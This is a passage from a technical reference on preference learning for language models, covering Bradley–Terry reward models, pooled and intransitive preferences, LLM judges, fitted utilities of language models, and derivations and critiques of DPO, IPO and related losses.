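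Even within a prompt, there are few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots. A reward model's training set might contain N responses and only N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing once. If every response had its own free score, nothing would connect the scores of different pairs, and the best fit would put each winner infinitely far above its loser. The network avoids this by giving similar scores to responses that it represents similarly.

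Sun and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is true and the true reward is a smooth function of the network's inputs, the estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow. Their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is close to the probability of the choice, so the bound is loose for pairs in which one response nearly always wins. They conclude that the network recovers the reward up to an additive constant. But when comparisons are made only within prompts, the data allow a separate constant for each prompt, and only the assumed smoothness of the network restricts how the constants can vary between prompts.

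Comparing responses to different prompts would link the rewards for one prompt to those for another. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason, that the gaps in reward tend to be larger and raters therefore make fewer mistakes. In their example, doubling the spread of the rewards raises the share of correct choices from 67.5% to 77.8%. But the method assumes that people can say whether a good sonnet is better than a correct proof. They may prefer to abstain, as Zhou and colleagues allow, or use a standard that they never apply when comparing responses to the same prompt.

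### When a ranking is enough

A developer who only wants to pick the best response needs the order of the rewards, not the differences between them. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does, so its scores need only form an ordinal scale. They propose getting such a ranking from an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without taking the opposing response as input. The log-odds of winning serve as the score.

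Their guarantee assumes that raters are more likely to choose correctly when the true reward gap is larger. If this holds for every pair, it amounts to a difference representation with an unknown link function. The guarantee therefore still relies on utility differences but doesn't require the link to be logistic.

When training averages rewards, a ranking of responses is not enough to compare language models. Suppose that three responses, a, b and c, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, or alternatively 2, 1.9 and 0. Both sets give the same ranking. Under the first set, a model that always gives b has the same average reward as one that gives a and c equally often. Under the second, the model that always gives b has the higher average, 1.9 compared with 1.

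Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train on a reward model, has the same optimum as in Kallus's setting, with response probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If β is 1 and the reference model gives the three responses equally often, the trained model's probabilities are:

| Response | Rewards 2, 1 and 0 | Rewards 2, 1.9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.67 | 0.49 |
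| b | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| c | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A developer who adds a helpfulness score to a safety score also relies on differences between scores. If raters agree more about safety than about helpfulness, the gaps between safety scores are larger, and safety gets more weight in the sum without anyone having chosen this.

### Pooling people who disagree

Most training sets combine choices from many raters, and the combined choices can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Three groups of equal size with the rankings "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b" produce the same two-thirds majorities as the earlier person whose ranking changed from one choice to the next. If every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward.

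The result is worse if the training set lacks one of the pairs. Without comparisons of a with c, the fit puts a 0.69 above b and b 0.69 above c, which matches both observed probabilities exactly. It then predicts that 80% of raters will choose a over c, but only a third do. A reward model's training data contain few closed loops of comparisons, so they seldom reveal such errors.

Pooling can also destroy a difference representation even when everybody agrees on the ranking. Suppose two equally large groups follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first with utilities of 6, 2, 1 and 0 for responses a, b, c and d, and the second with 2.1, 2, 1 and 0. The groups disagree only about how much better a is than the rest.

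| Choice | First group | Second group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.982 | 0.525 | 0.754 |
| b over c | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| c over d | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| a over c | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.872 |
| b over d | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| a over d | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.944 |

The pooled choices satisfy strict stochastic transitivity, as they must when every group satisfies it with the same ranking. But they violate the quadruple condition, which requires P(a,c) to be at least P(b,d) because P(a,b) is larger than P(c,d). P(a,c) is smaller than P(b,d) because the first group is already almost certain to choose a over b, so replacing b with the worse option c can hardly raise its probability of choosing a. Neither group is that close to certain when choosing c over d, so replacing c with the better option b can still raise both groups' probabilities.

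An experimenter would need more than 10,000 choices per pair to separate 0.872 from 0.881 by two standard errors, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the violation. The scale is distorted much more. With all pairs compared equally often, the best logistic fit puts option a about 1.04 above option b, while the two groups' utility gaps average 2.05. The fit understates the first group's strong preference because a choice probability cannot exceed 1, however much someone cares.

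Pooled choices can still have a difference representation. The earlier mixture of hurried and unhurried choices kept its representation because the utilities were the same in both halves and only the noise differed. The pooled choices of Sun and colleagues' raters also have a difference representation, since the raters' biases are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

### What a fitted reward recovers from a mixed group

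In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any values.

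This is because a logistic fit matches predicted wins to observed wins even when no utility function underlies the choices, just as it does with the wrong link function. Sun and colleagues' classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, so it gives the same ranking under the same conditions.

Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses "a, b, c" and 40% rank them "b, c, a". Then a beats each of the others with probability 0.6, while b beats c with probability 1 and a with probability 0.4. The probabilities add up to 1.4 for b and 1.2 for a, so the reward model ranks b first. Without c in the data, it would rank a first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

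The learned reward can also rank responses differently from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it lowers utility by one unit for each of the richer 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by ten for each of the others. Average utility rises by 1.2, but 80% of users choose the response without the grant, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

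A different training method cannot solve this in general. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, each rater always picks the response she prefers, so her choices reveal only her ranking. Cutting the benefit to low-income students from ten units to two would not change any choices, but mentioning the grant would then lower average utility. Because the choices are the same, no algorithm can give the right answer in both cases. Average utility and Borda count do rank responses the same way if the raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions.

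Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context by training networks that output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They used a dataset of chatbot conversations in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. One version of their method fits a normal distribution to each response's utility. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

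They also gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs when trained on the helpfulness data, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness data, and 25.1% when trained on both. With a distribution of utilities for each response, they could rank responses by a pessimistic estimate instead of the average. In their best version, this reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Ranking by the average of the same distributions gave a rate of 32.1%, so the benefit came from using the pessimistic estimate.

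Another approach is to estimate the separate rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fit mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own utilities and share of the choices. They applied this method to human answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. The mixture had the equivalent of 2.57 equally weighted components, so a single scale would have merged several patterns of judgment.

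### Models that score pairs directly

A network can also take both responses as input and predict which one people will choose. Its predictions need not satisfy any of the axioms, so testing the axioms can now reveal violations. Even balance often fails, because the network processes the responses in sequence and its prediction changes with their order. Comparing K responses with one another takes about K² evaluations, while a reward model needs only K.

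Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that avoids both problems. It evaluates each response once and gives it a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a has the coordinates (a₁, a₂), b has the coordinates (b₁, b₂), and

P(a,b) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, so balance always holds. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if a, b and c are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next one in a fixed direction around the circle with probability 0.70. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that satisfies balance.

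Zhang and colleagues first tested their model on four sets of cyclic preferences. They built these from an existing dataset by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, such as from honesty to helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if the test covers all three equally, the reward model could score at most 67%. Three of its four results were close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as guessing at random. The experiment shows that their model can represent cyclic preferences, but because the cycles are artificial, it doesn't show that people have them.

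On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the general model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. When both started from one with 8 billion, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench compares a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt, and a single score per response could get every such pair right, so these gains are not evidence of cycles either. The extra coordinates may instead make the network easier to train.

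Training language models on the two kinds of score has given mixed results. After three rounds with Zhang and colleagues' own training method and the smaller preference models, the language model trained on general preference scores won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo, and the one trained on Bradley–Terry scores won 44.2%. However, the first model's answers were about 20% longer, and after an adjustment for length its win rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for the second.

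### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Its choice probabilities are much easier to study than people's because an experimenter can ask about every pair as often as she likes and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two LLM judges on other chatbots' responses to the same instructions. They showed the judge each pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three chatbots' responses were intransitive.

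| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| The better two are similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| The weaker two are similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| All three are similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Random choice would make 25% of triples cyclic, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the responses changed its verdict on at least one pair. Order also explains part of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity, but some cycles remained on instructions where its verdicts did not depend on order. Both judges are now old, and GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger one, had far fewer cycles, so current models may do better.

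Changing the prompt helped little. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the responses but increased the number of cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) instead filters the judge's training data, using graphs of which response beats which to find and remove intransitive preferences.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, but a weaker kind of inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o's. Under any difference representation, the two would then do equally well against a third chatbot, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 and GPT-4-Turbo 0.72. The judge could still have a utility function for each instruction, since averaging over instructions pools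 different scales, just as averaging over raters does.

Such inconsistencies matter for leaderboards that compare every chatbot with a single fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each in turn as the opponent, and only 20% kept the same position throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which averages out the judge's inconsistencies but doesn't change the judge, raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964.

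### Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines language models' preferences between states of the world instead of between responses. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and concentrated on the comparisons they expected to be most informative.

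To these choices they fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(σ²(a) + σ²(b))).

This formula is not a difference representation unless the variances are equal. Suppose a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 1 and 1. Then P(a,b) is 0.60, P(b,c) is 0.76 and P(a,c) is 0.69, which violates strong transitivity. The formula is a case of He and Natenzon's moderate utility model, because the square root in the denominator satisfies the triangle inequality for distances. As in that model, the means rank the outcomes, but equal probabilities need not imply equal gaps between the means.

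Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. They interpret this as evidence that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. These results are good evidence that the largest models can rank the outcomes, but weak evidence about utility differences. To calculate accuracy, they reduced each choice probability to a preference for one outcome, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same.

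Lotteries are a better test of utility differences because they provide an independent check that choices between certain outcomes cannot. Mazeika and colleagues added options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, fitted utilities to them in the same way, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, but this does not show that the error is small in any of them.

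Mazeika and colleagues' most widely noticed results are exchange rates, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate describes a point of indifference, so in principle it depends only on the ranking, not on the size of utility gaps. But to find these rates, they fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If two curves are nearly parallel and nearly flat, a small error in either can change the exchange rate by a large factor.

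A more basic objection is that a model's answers may be unstable. If a language model always answers "A", whatever the options, averaging over both orders gives every pair a probability of one half, which looks like perfect indifference. The procedure imposes balance on the data and so cannot test it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the method with 136 to 168 outcomes in each of several domains, similarly gives each option half a vote when a model refuses or gives no usable answer. This keeps the fit simple, but refusing to choose between two groups of people is not the same as judging them equal.

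The noise in a model's answers also depends partly on temperature, a parameter users can adjust that divides the log-odds of the two possible answers. Doubling the temperature halves every log-odds, so a model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula when it answers immediately will still follow it, but with utility gaps half as large. The absolute size of a fitted gap therefore depends on the temperature the experimenter chose, and only ratios of gaps can describe the model.

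Chawla and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a single scale fits. They asked seven openly available language models to compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, characters from the Moral Machine, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atomic isotopes. Each model saw every pair in both orders under four wordings, with random labels for the options. In nearly all cases, the choices violated strong transitivity by more than sampling error would explain. With the wording and order held fixed, the violations were significant for every model on every task.

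In one example, the language model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain such data. Their conclusion is slightly broader than their test supports, because they simulated the noise on only one scale, based on how often each item won. The conclusion also does not cover the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the noise vary between outcomes and so permits violations of strong transitivity. A genuine cycle like the one above would rule out that model too.

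These results are compatible with a cycle rate below 1%. Cycles are most common among close alternatives, as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 very different ones are usually far apart in utility. Strong transitivity can also fail without any cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from several internally consistent orderings, perhaps because millions of people with different values wrote its training text. Their mixture model often predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry scale. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers on the Moral Machine took the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Any such mixture must satisfy Regenwetter's triangle inequality, so checking the inequality would test the proposal without fitting the orderings.

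Their own results suggest that it is not the whole explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, strong transitivity failed even though one ordering received nearly all the weight. Five of these eight involved cities or isotopes, where the question has a correct answer, so conflicting values should play no part. Some pairs may be easier for a language model to compare than others, as they are for people comparing rectangles and squares. The model's choices could then follow a single utility function and still have no difference representation.

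## Preference optimization with a general link

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's pairwise choices without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by assuming that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Developers have since proposed many variants, some with other loss functions. Zhou and colleagues try to ground these variants in choice theory, using axioms that trace back to Debreu's.

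### Deriving DPO

The derivation has three steps.

**The objective.** As in Kallus's setting, the developer wants a language model π that earns a high reward but stays close to a reference model π_ref. For each prompt x, she maximizes

(average of r(x,y) when π writes the response) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. The best model has the form given earlier. With its constant written out, it is

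π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model.

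**The choice model.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). When we subtract the two rewards, β ln Z(x) cancels and the probability is σ(Δ), where

Δ = β ln(π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β ln(π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

The developer replaces π\* with the model she is training and minimizes the average of −ln σ(Δ), where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one. Minimizing this log loss makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the model.

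In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, where β is 1, the best model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. Each value is the response's reward minus ln Z(x), which is 1.309, so consecutive values still differ by exactly 1.

The second step uses the difference representation. A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to calculate Z(x), and DPO avoids the calculation because the choice probability depends on a difference of rewards, where Z(x) cancels. If the probability depended on the two rewards in some other way, as a simply scalable model allows, Z(x) would remain in the formula. The cancellation would work with any link, not just the logistic.

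Since the trained model's log-probability ratios serve as utilities, its predicted choices always have a difference representation, as a reward model's do.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update's size is proportional to σ(−Δ), the probability the model currently assigns to the opposite choice, so pairs the model already predicts well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with.

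### A squared loss and a linear link

The log loss keeps falling as Δ grows. If raters always choose y₁ over y₂, the best Δ is infinite, and the trained model gives y₂ a probability of zero however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this can happen easily with real data. If 80% of raters would choose y₁ but the developer asks only one rater, the result looks unanimous whichever response that rater picks. They argue that reinforcement learning on a reward model is less affected because, in practice, developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

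Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability that the trained model's response beats a response from a fixed comparison model, with the same penalty for leaving the reference model. They write τ for β and reduce the problem to a squared loss:

(ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − 1/(2τ))².

In IPO, each comparison moves the difference of log-ratios towards a finite margin, 1/(2τ). Suppose there are only two responses, raters always choose the first, and the reference model gives both the same probability. IPO then gives the first response a probability of 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.993 when τ is 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

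IPO doesn't assume that a utility function exists. At the optimum, the log-ratios of two responses differ by the difference in their average win rates, divided by τ. A response's average win rate is its Borda count, so IPO uses the Borda count itself as the reward, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit only ranks responses by it.

If people's choices come from utilities, the squared loss recovers them when the link is linear. With P(a,b) = 1/2 + k(u(a) − u(b)), replacing b with a changes the win rate against every opponent by k(u(a) − u(b)), so the difference in average win rates is proportional to the utility gap. Other links generally distort the gaps, but only slightly when all the gaps are small, because any smooth link is nearly straight close to zero. Similarly, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that near the reference model, every smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at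 zero is approximately a squared loss, apart from a rescaling of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also give an example in which the two methods disagree about the best of four responses. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth and DPO the first. They attribute the difference to the lopsided 99% result. But when all pairs are equally common, a fully trained DPO model starting from equal probabilities must also favour the fourth, because a logistic fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the fourth and 0.50 for the first. Uneven sampling or incomplete training must therefore explain DPO's choice.

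With either method, the learned utility measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not the probability itself. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can therefore reach zero IPO loss and still be more likely to give the rejected response than the chosen one. For example, if τ is 0.1, the target margin is 5. If the reference model is e⁶ (about 400) times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one, then the trained model is still e (about 2.7) times as likely to give it at zero loss.

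### Zhou and colleagues' axioms

Debreu's theorem would allow links other than the logistic and the linear, but its solvability axiom requires an uncountable set of alternatives. Zhou and colleagues meet this requirement by adding lotteries over responses. For the lottery aλb, which gives a with probability λ and b otherwise, they average the choice probabilities of the two outcomes, not their utilities. This rule suits training data because raters compare responses that a language model has already sampled.

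Zhou and colleagues then require these lotteries to meet two conditions. The first is the local choice structure described earlier, which specifies the options people can compare without abstaining. It must hold for every weight λ strictly between 0 and 1. The second, monotonicity, needs to hold for only one weight.

From these conditions, their Theorem 4.2 derives a utility function u and a strictly increasing link F, with values between 0 and 1, such that

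P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)) and F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

If the rater can abstain, the balance condition F(z) + F(−z) = 1 is replaced by the inequality F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. When two responses have a utility gap of z, the rater abstains with probability 1 − F(z) − F(−z).

The proof has three parts:

1. A lottery that gives a in either case is the same as a. The conditions on lotteries therefore also hold for plain responses.
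2. Lotteries supply solvability. Suppose that a beats c with probability 0.9 and b beats c with probability 0.4. To attain 0.7, we can use a lottery that gives a with probability (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6 and b otherwise.
3. The theorem from the second volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, then supplies u. Larger utility gaps have larger choice probabilities, so we can draw an increasing link through them.

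### Checking the axioms

Zhou and colleagues' paper is on the programme of the machine learning conference ICML 2026. No public review, reply or correction seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The calculations in this part are original to this reference.

Zhou and colleagues present abstention as a main advantage of their framework, but their axioms rule it out for every pair of responses. Suppose that raters abstain 10% of the time when they compare a with b. Now suppose a rater compares two independent draws from the lottery that gives a or b with equal probability. The draws differ half the time, so she abstains 5% of the time. But under the local choice structure, nobody abstains when comparing a lottery with itself. In general, if raters abstain between a and b at rate s, they abstain between aλb and itself at rate 2λ(1 − λ)s, which is zero only if s is zero.

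If we applied the rule about identical options only to plain responses, raters could abstain, but only when one response had a higher utility than the other. A response compared with itself has a utility gap of zero, so F(0) must be 1/2. Any two responses with equal utility would then each win half the time, which leaves no room for abstention. Yet we would most expect abstention when options are about equally good. For example, people might decline to choose between two equally good candidates for conference speaker with very different profiles.

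**Monotonicity.** Zhou and colleagues say that their framework includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. To test this, suppose that a, b and c have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 and that the link is logistic. Then a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.881, and a beats c with probability 0.982. Write (ac) for the lottery that gives a with probability 0.8 and c otherwise, and similarly for other pairs. We can compare two triples:

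| Triple | First over second | Second over third | First over third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ac), b, c | 0.728 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| (ab), (ba), (cb) | 0.728 | 0.836 | 0.930 |

For example, averaging gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728 that (ac) beats b. The first steps are equal and the second step is larger in the top row, so monotonicity requires the top row's overall probability to be at least as large as that of the row below, but it is 0.045 smaller.

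A different weight would not help. Let p be the probability that a beats b, which is also the probability that b beats c, and let r be the probability that a beats c. The first steps are equal for every λ. The second step is larger in the top row by

λ(1 − λ)(2p − 1/2 − r),

and the overall probability in the top row is smaller by exactly the same amount. Under the logistic link, 2p − 1/2 − r is 0.280, so the violation occurs for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Restricting monotonicity to triples in which each option beats the next, as suggested earlier, would not prevent it either. Both triples have this form when λ is at least 1/2, and a lottery with a smaller weight is the same as one with a larger weight and its outcomes swapped.

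The violation disappears if r − 1/2 = 2(p − 1/2), so that doubling the utility gap doubles the advantage over one half. A linear link has this property. For example, with p = 0.7 and r = 0.9, both differences are zero. Any link without this property violates monotonicity for three equally spaced responses, because we can swap the roles of the two triples if 2p − 1/2 − r is negative.

The logistic chooser has a difference representation, since we started from her utilities and link, and her choices among plain responses satisfy monotonicity. But the axioms don't cover her, because they require a condition on lotteries that a utility function for plain responses need not satisfy. They therefore exclude the choice model from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

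We could instead give each lottery the average utility of its outcomes. The logistic representation would then extend to lotteries, and monotonicity would hold for them too. But this is the expected utility hypothesis, which often fails in experiments, and it doesn't describe a rater who sees only the responses drawn. Zhou and colleagues mention that raters could be shown the lotteries themselves if we add an axiom about compound lotteries, but their proof relies on averaging probabilities throughout.

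The proof of Theorem 4.2 also has a gap, because the theorem it relies on requires solvability and monotonicity to hold for the same set of options. Plain responses satisfy monotonicity but usually not solvability. Lotteries satisfy solvability if their weights can vary, but Zhou and colleagues assume monotonicity only among lotteries with one fixed weight. Monotonicity without solvability is not enough in general, as the six-wine example showed.

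Assuming monotonicity for lotteries of all weights would repair the theorem, but only for linear links. In the logistic example, suppose one lottery gives a with probability 0.6 and b otherwise, and another gives a with probability 0.8 and c otherwise. Both beat b with probability 0.728, so monotonicity requires them to beat c with equal probability. But the first beats c with probability 0.942 and the second with probability 0.886.

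We can construct such a pair of lotteries whenever a beats b and b beats c. They do equally well against c only if

P(a,c) − 1/2 = (P(a,b) − 1/2) + (P(b,c) − 1/2).

If this holds for all such triples, the probabilities have a linear link. A different proof might establish the theorem with monotonicity for just one weight, but the axioms would still exclude the Bradley–Terry example.

### Pairing any loss with any link

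Zhou and colleagues call Theorem 4.3 their main result. It concerns the training loss and doesn't depend on the choice axioms, so the problems above don't affect it.

Suppose that a model predicts that y₁ will beat y₂ with probability q. It pays a penalty of ℓ₁(q) if y₁ wins and ℓ₀(q) if y₁ loses. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

pℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)ℓ₀(q).

The pair of penalties is a strictly proper loss if, for every p, the expected penalty is lowest only at q = p. The log loss, with penalties −ln q and −ln(1 − q), has this property.

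The theorem takes any strictly increasing function ψ, which serves as the training loss, and any strictly increasing link G. It says that some strictly proper loss satisfies

ψ(z) = ℓ₀(G(z)).

The construction is short if the functions are smooth and G takes every value between 0 and 1. For each probability q, we find the z with G(z) = q and set ℓ₀(q) = ψ(z). We then choose ℓ₁ so that its slope is −(1 − q)/q times the slope of ℓ₀. The slope of the expected penalty is the slope of ℓ₀ multiplied by (q − p)/q. This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. The argument does not require ψ to be convex.

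In DPO, the link and the loss determine each other. The difference between the two penalties of the log loss, ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q), is the log-odds ln(q/(1 − q)), and the logistic link is its inverse. Theorem 4.3 shows that this relationship is not necessary, so a developer can choose an increasing ψ for practical reasons without first deriving it from a model of human choice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a DPO-style method can work without a human choice model.

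### What the learned scores mean

This conclusion is correct about which losses a developer may write down, but it doesn't mean that the learned scores equal people's utilities, since training uses only half of the proper loss. Every comparison contributes ψ(−Δ), which is ℓ₀ applied to the predicted chance that the rejected response would win. Training never uses the other penalty, ℓ₁, which is the part constructed in the theorem to make the loss proper.

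If raters choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p, the average loss for this pair is

pψ(−Δ) + (1 − p)ψ(Δ).

When ψ is smooth and the minimum is finite, the best Δ satisfies

p/(1 − p) = ψ′(Δ)/ψ′(−Δ),

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. The link G has dropped out. So the developer can say that she has paired her loss with any link she likes, and training will produce the same scores. They match people's utilities only if people's actual link happens to be the one that ψ implies.

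The table, again calculated for this reference, gives the best Δ for a single pair under several losses. The non-convex loss in the last row comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

| Loss for a learned gap of Δ | Gap when 60% choose y₁ | Gap when 80% choose y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−Δ)) | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Logistic with a margin of 1, ln(1 + e^(1 − Δ)) | 0.73 | 2.15 |
| Exponential, e^(−Δ) | 0.20 | 0.69 |
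| Squared, (Δ − 1)² | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Non-convex, with a = 3 | 0.20 | No limit |

The exponential loss implies the same link as the logistic loss, except that all its gaps are half as large. The other losses change the relative sizes of the gaps. Theorem 4.3 doesn't cover the squared loss, which starts to rise again once the gap passes the margin.

For a single pair, every increasing ψ gives the higher score to the response that most raters choose. Nishimori et al. (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward that preserves the true ranking is sufficient to improve a language model, even when some labels are wrong. But for finding the best model, the sizes of the reward gaps also matter, because they determine the best balance between reward and closeness to the reference model, as in the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 or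 2, 1.9 and 0.

### Margins, length and other penalties

Several variants of DPO, including SimPO (Yu Meng and colleagues, 2024), subtract a margin γ from Δ, so the loss stays substantial until the chosen response is well ahead. Zhou and colleagues show that adding a constant to one of the two penalties of a proper loss leaves it proper, and that the constant acts as a margin. They compare this margin to home advantage in sport and say their choice model allows any nonnegative margin.

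The loss remains proper, but the margin is inconsistent with the choice model. With a margin, the link is F(z) = σ(z − γ), so F(0) is less than 1/2 unless γ is zero. If γ is 1, F(0) is 0.27, so a rater who compared two copies of the same response would choose each copy 27% of the time and abstain the other 46%. This contradicts the requirement that nobody abstains between identical options. Raters in ordinary training data must pick a response, so the margin doesn't represent anything about them and only stretches the learned gaps, as in the table.

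Zhou and colleagues also derive corrections for length. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer responses have lower probabilities. SimPO corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. If one response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −150, and another has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −80, the second is more probable, but the first has the higher score per token (−1.5 compared with −1.6). Zhou and colleagues derive this correction by finding the single probability that best approximates the probabilities of all the tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a reason to use the formula, but it isn't evidence that people's utilities depend on the average log-probability per token.

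The framework can also replace the penalty for leaving the reference model. It requires that the model produced by one round of training be the best starting point for the next, whatever the rewards. This leads to the Bregman divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels for all of them, so the method never needs Z(x) or its equivalent.

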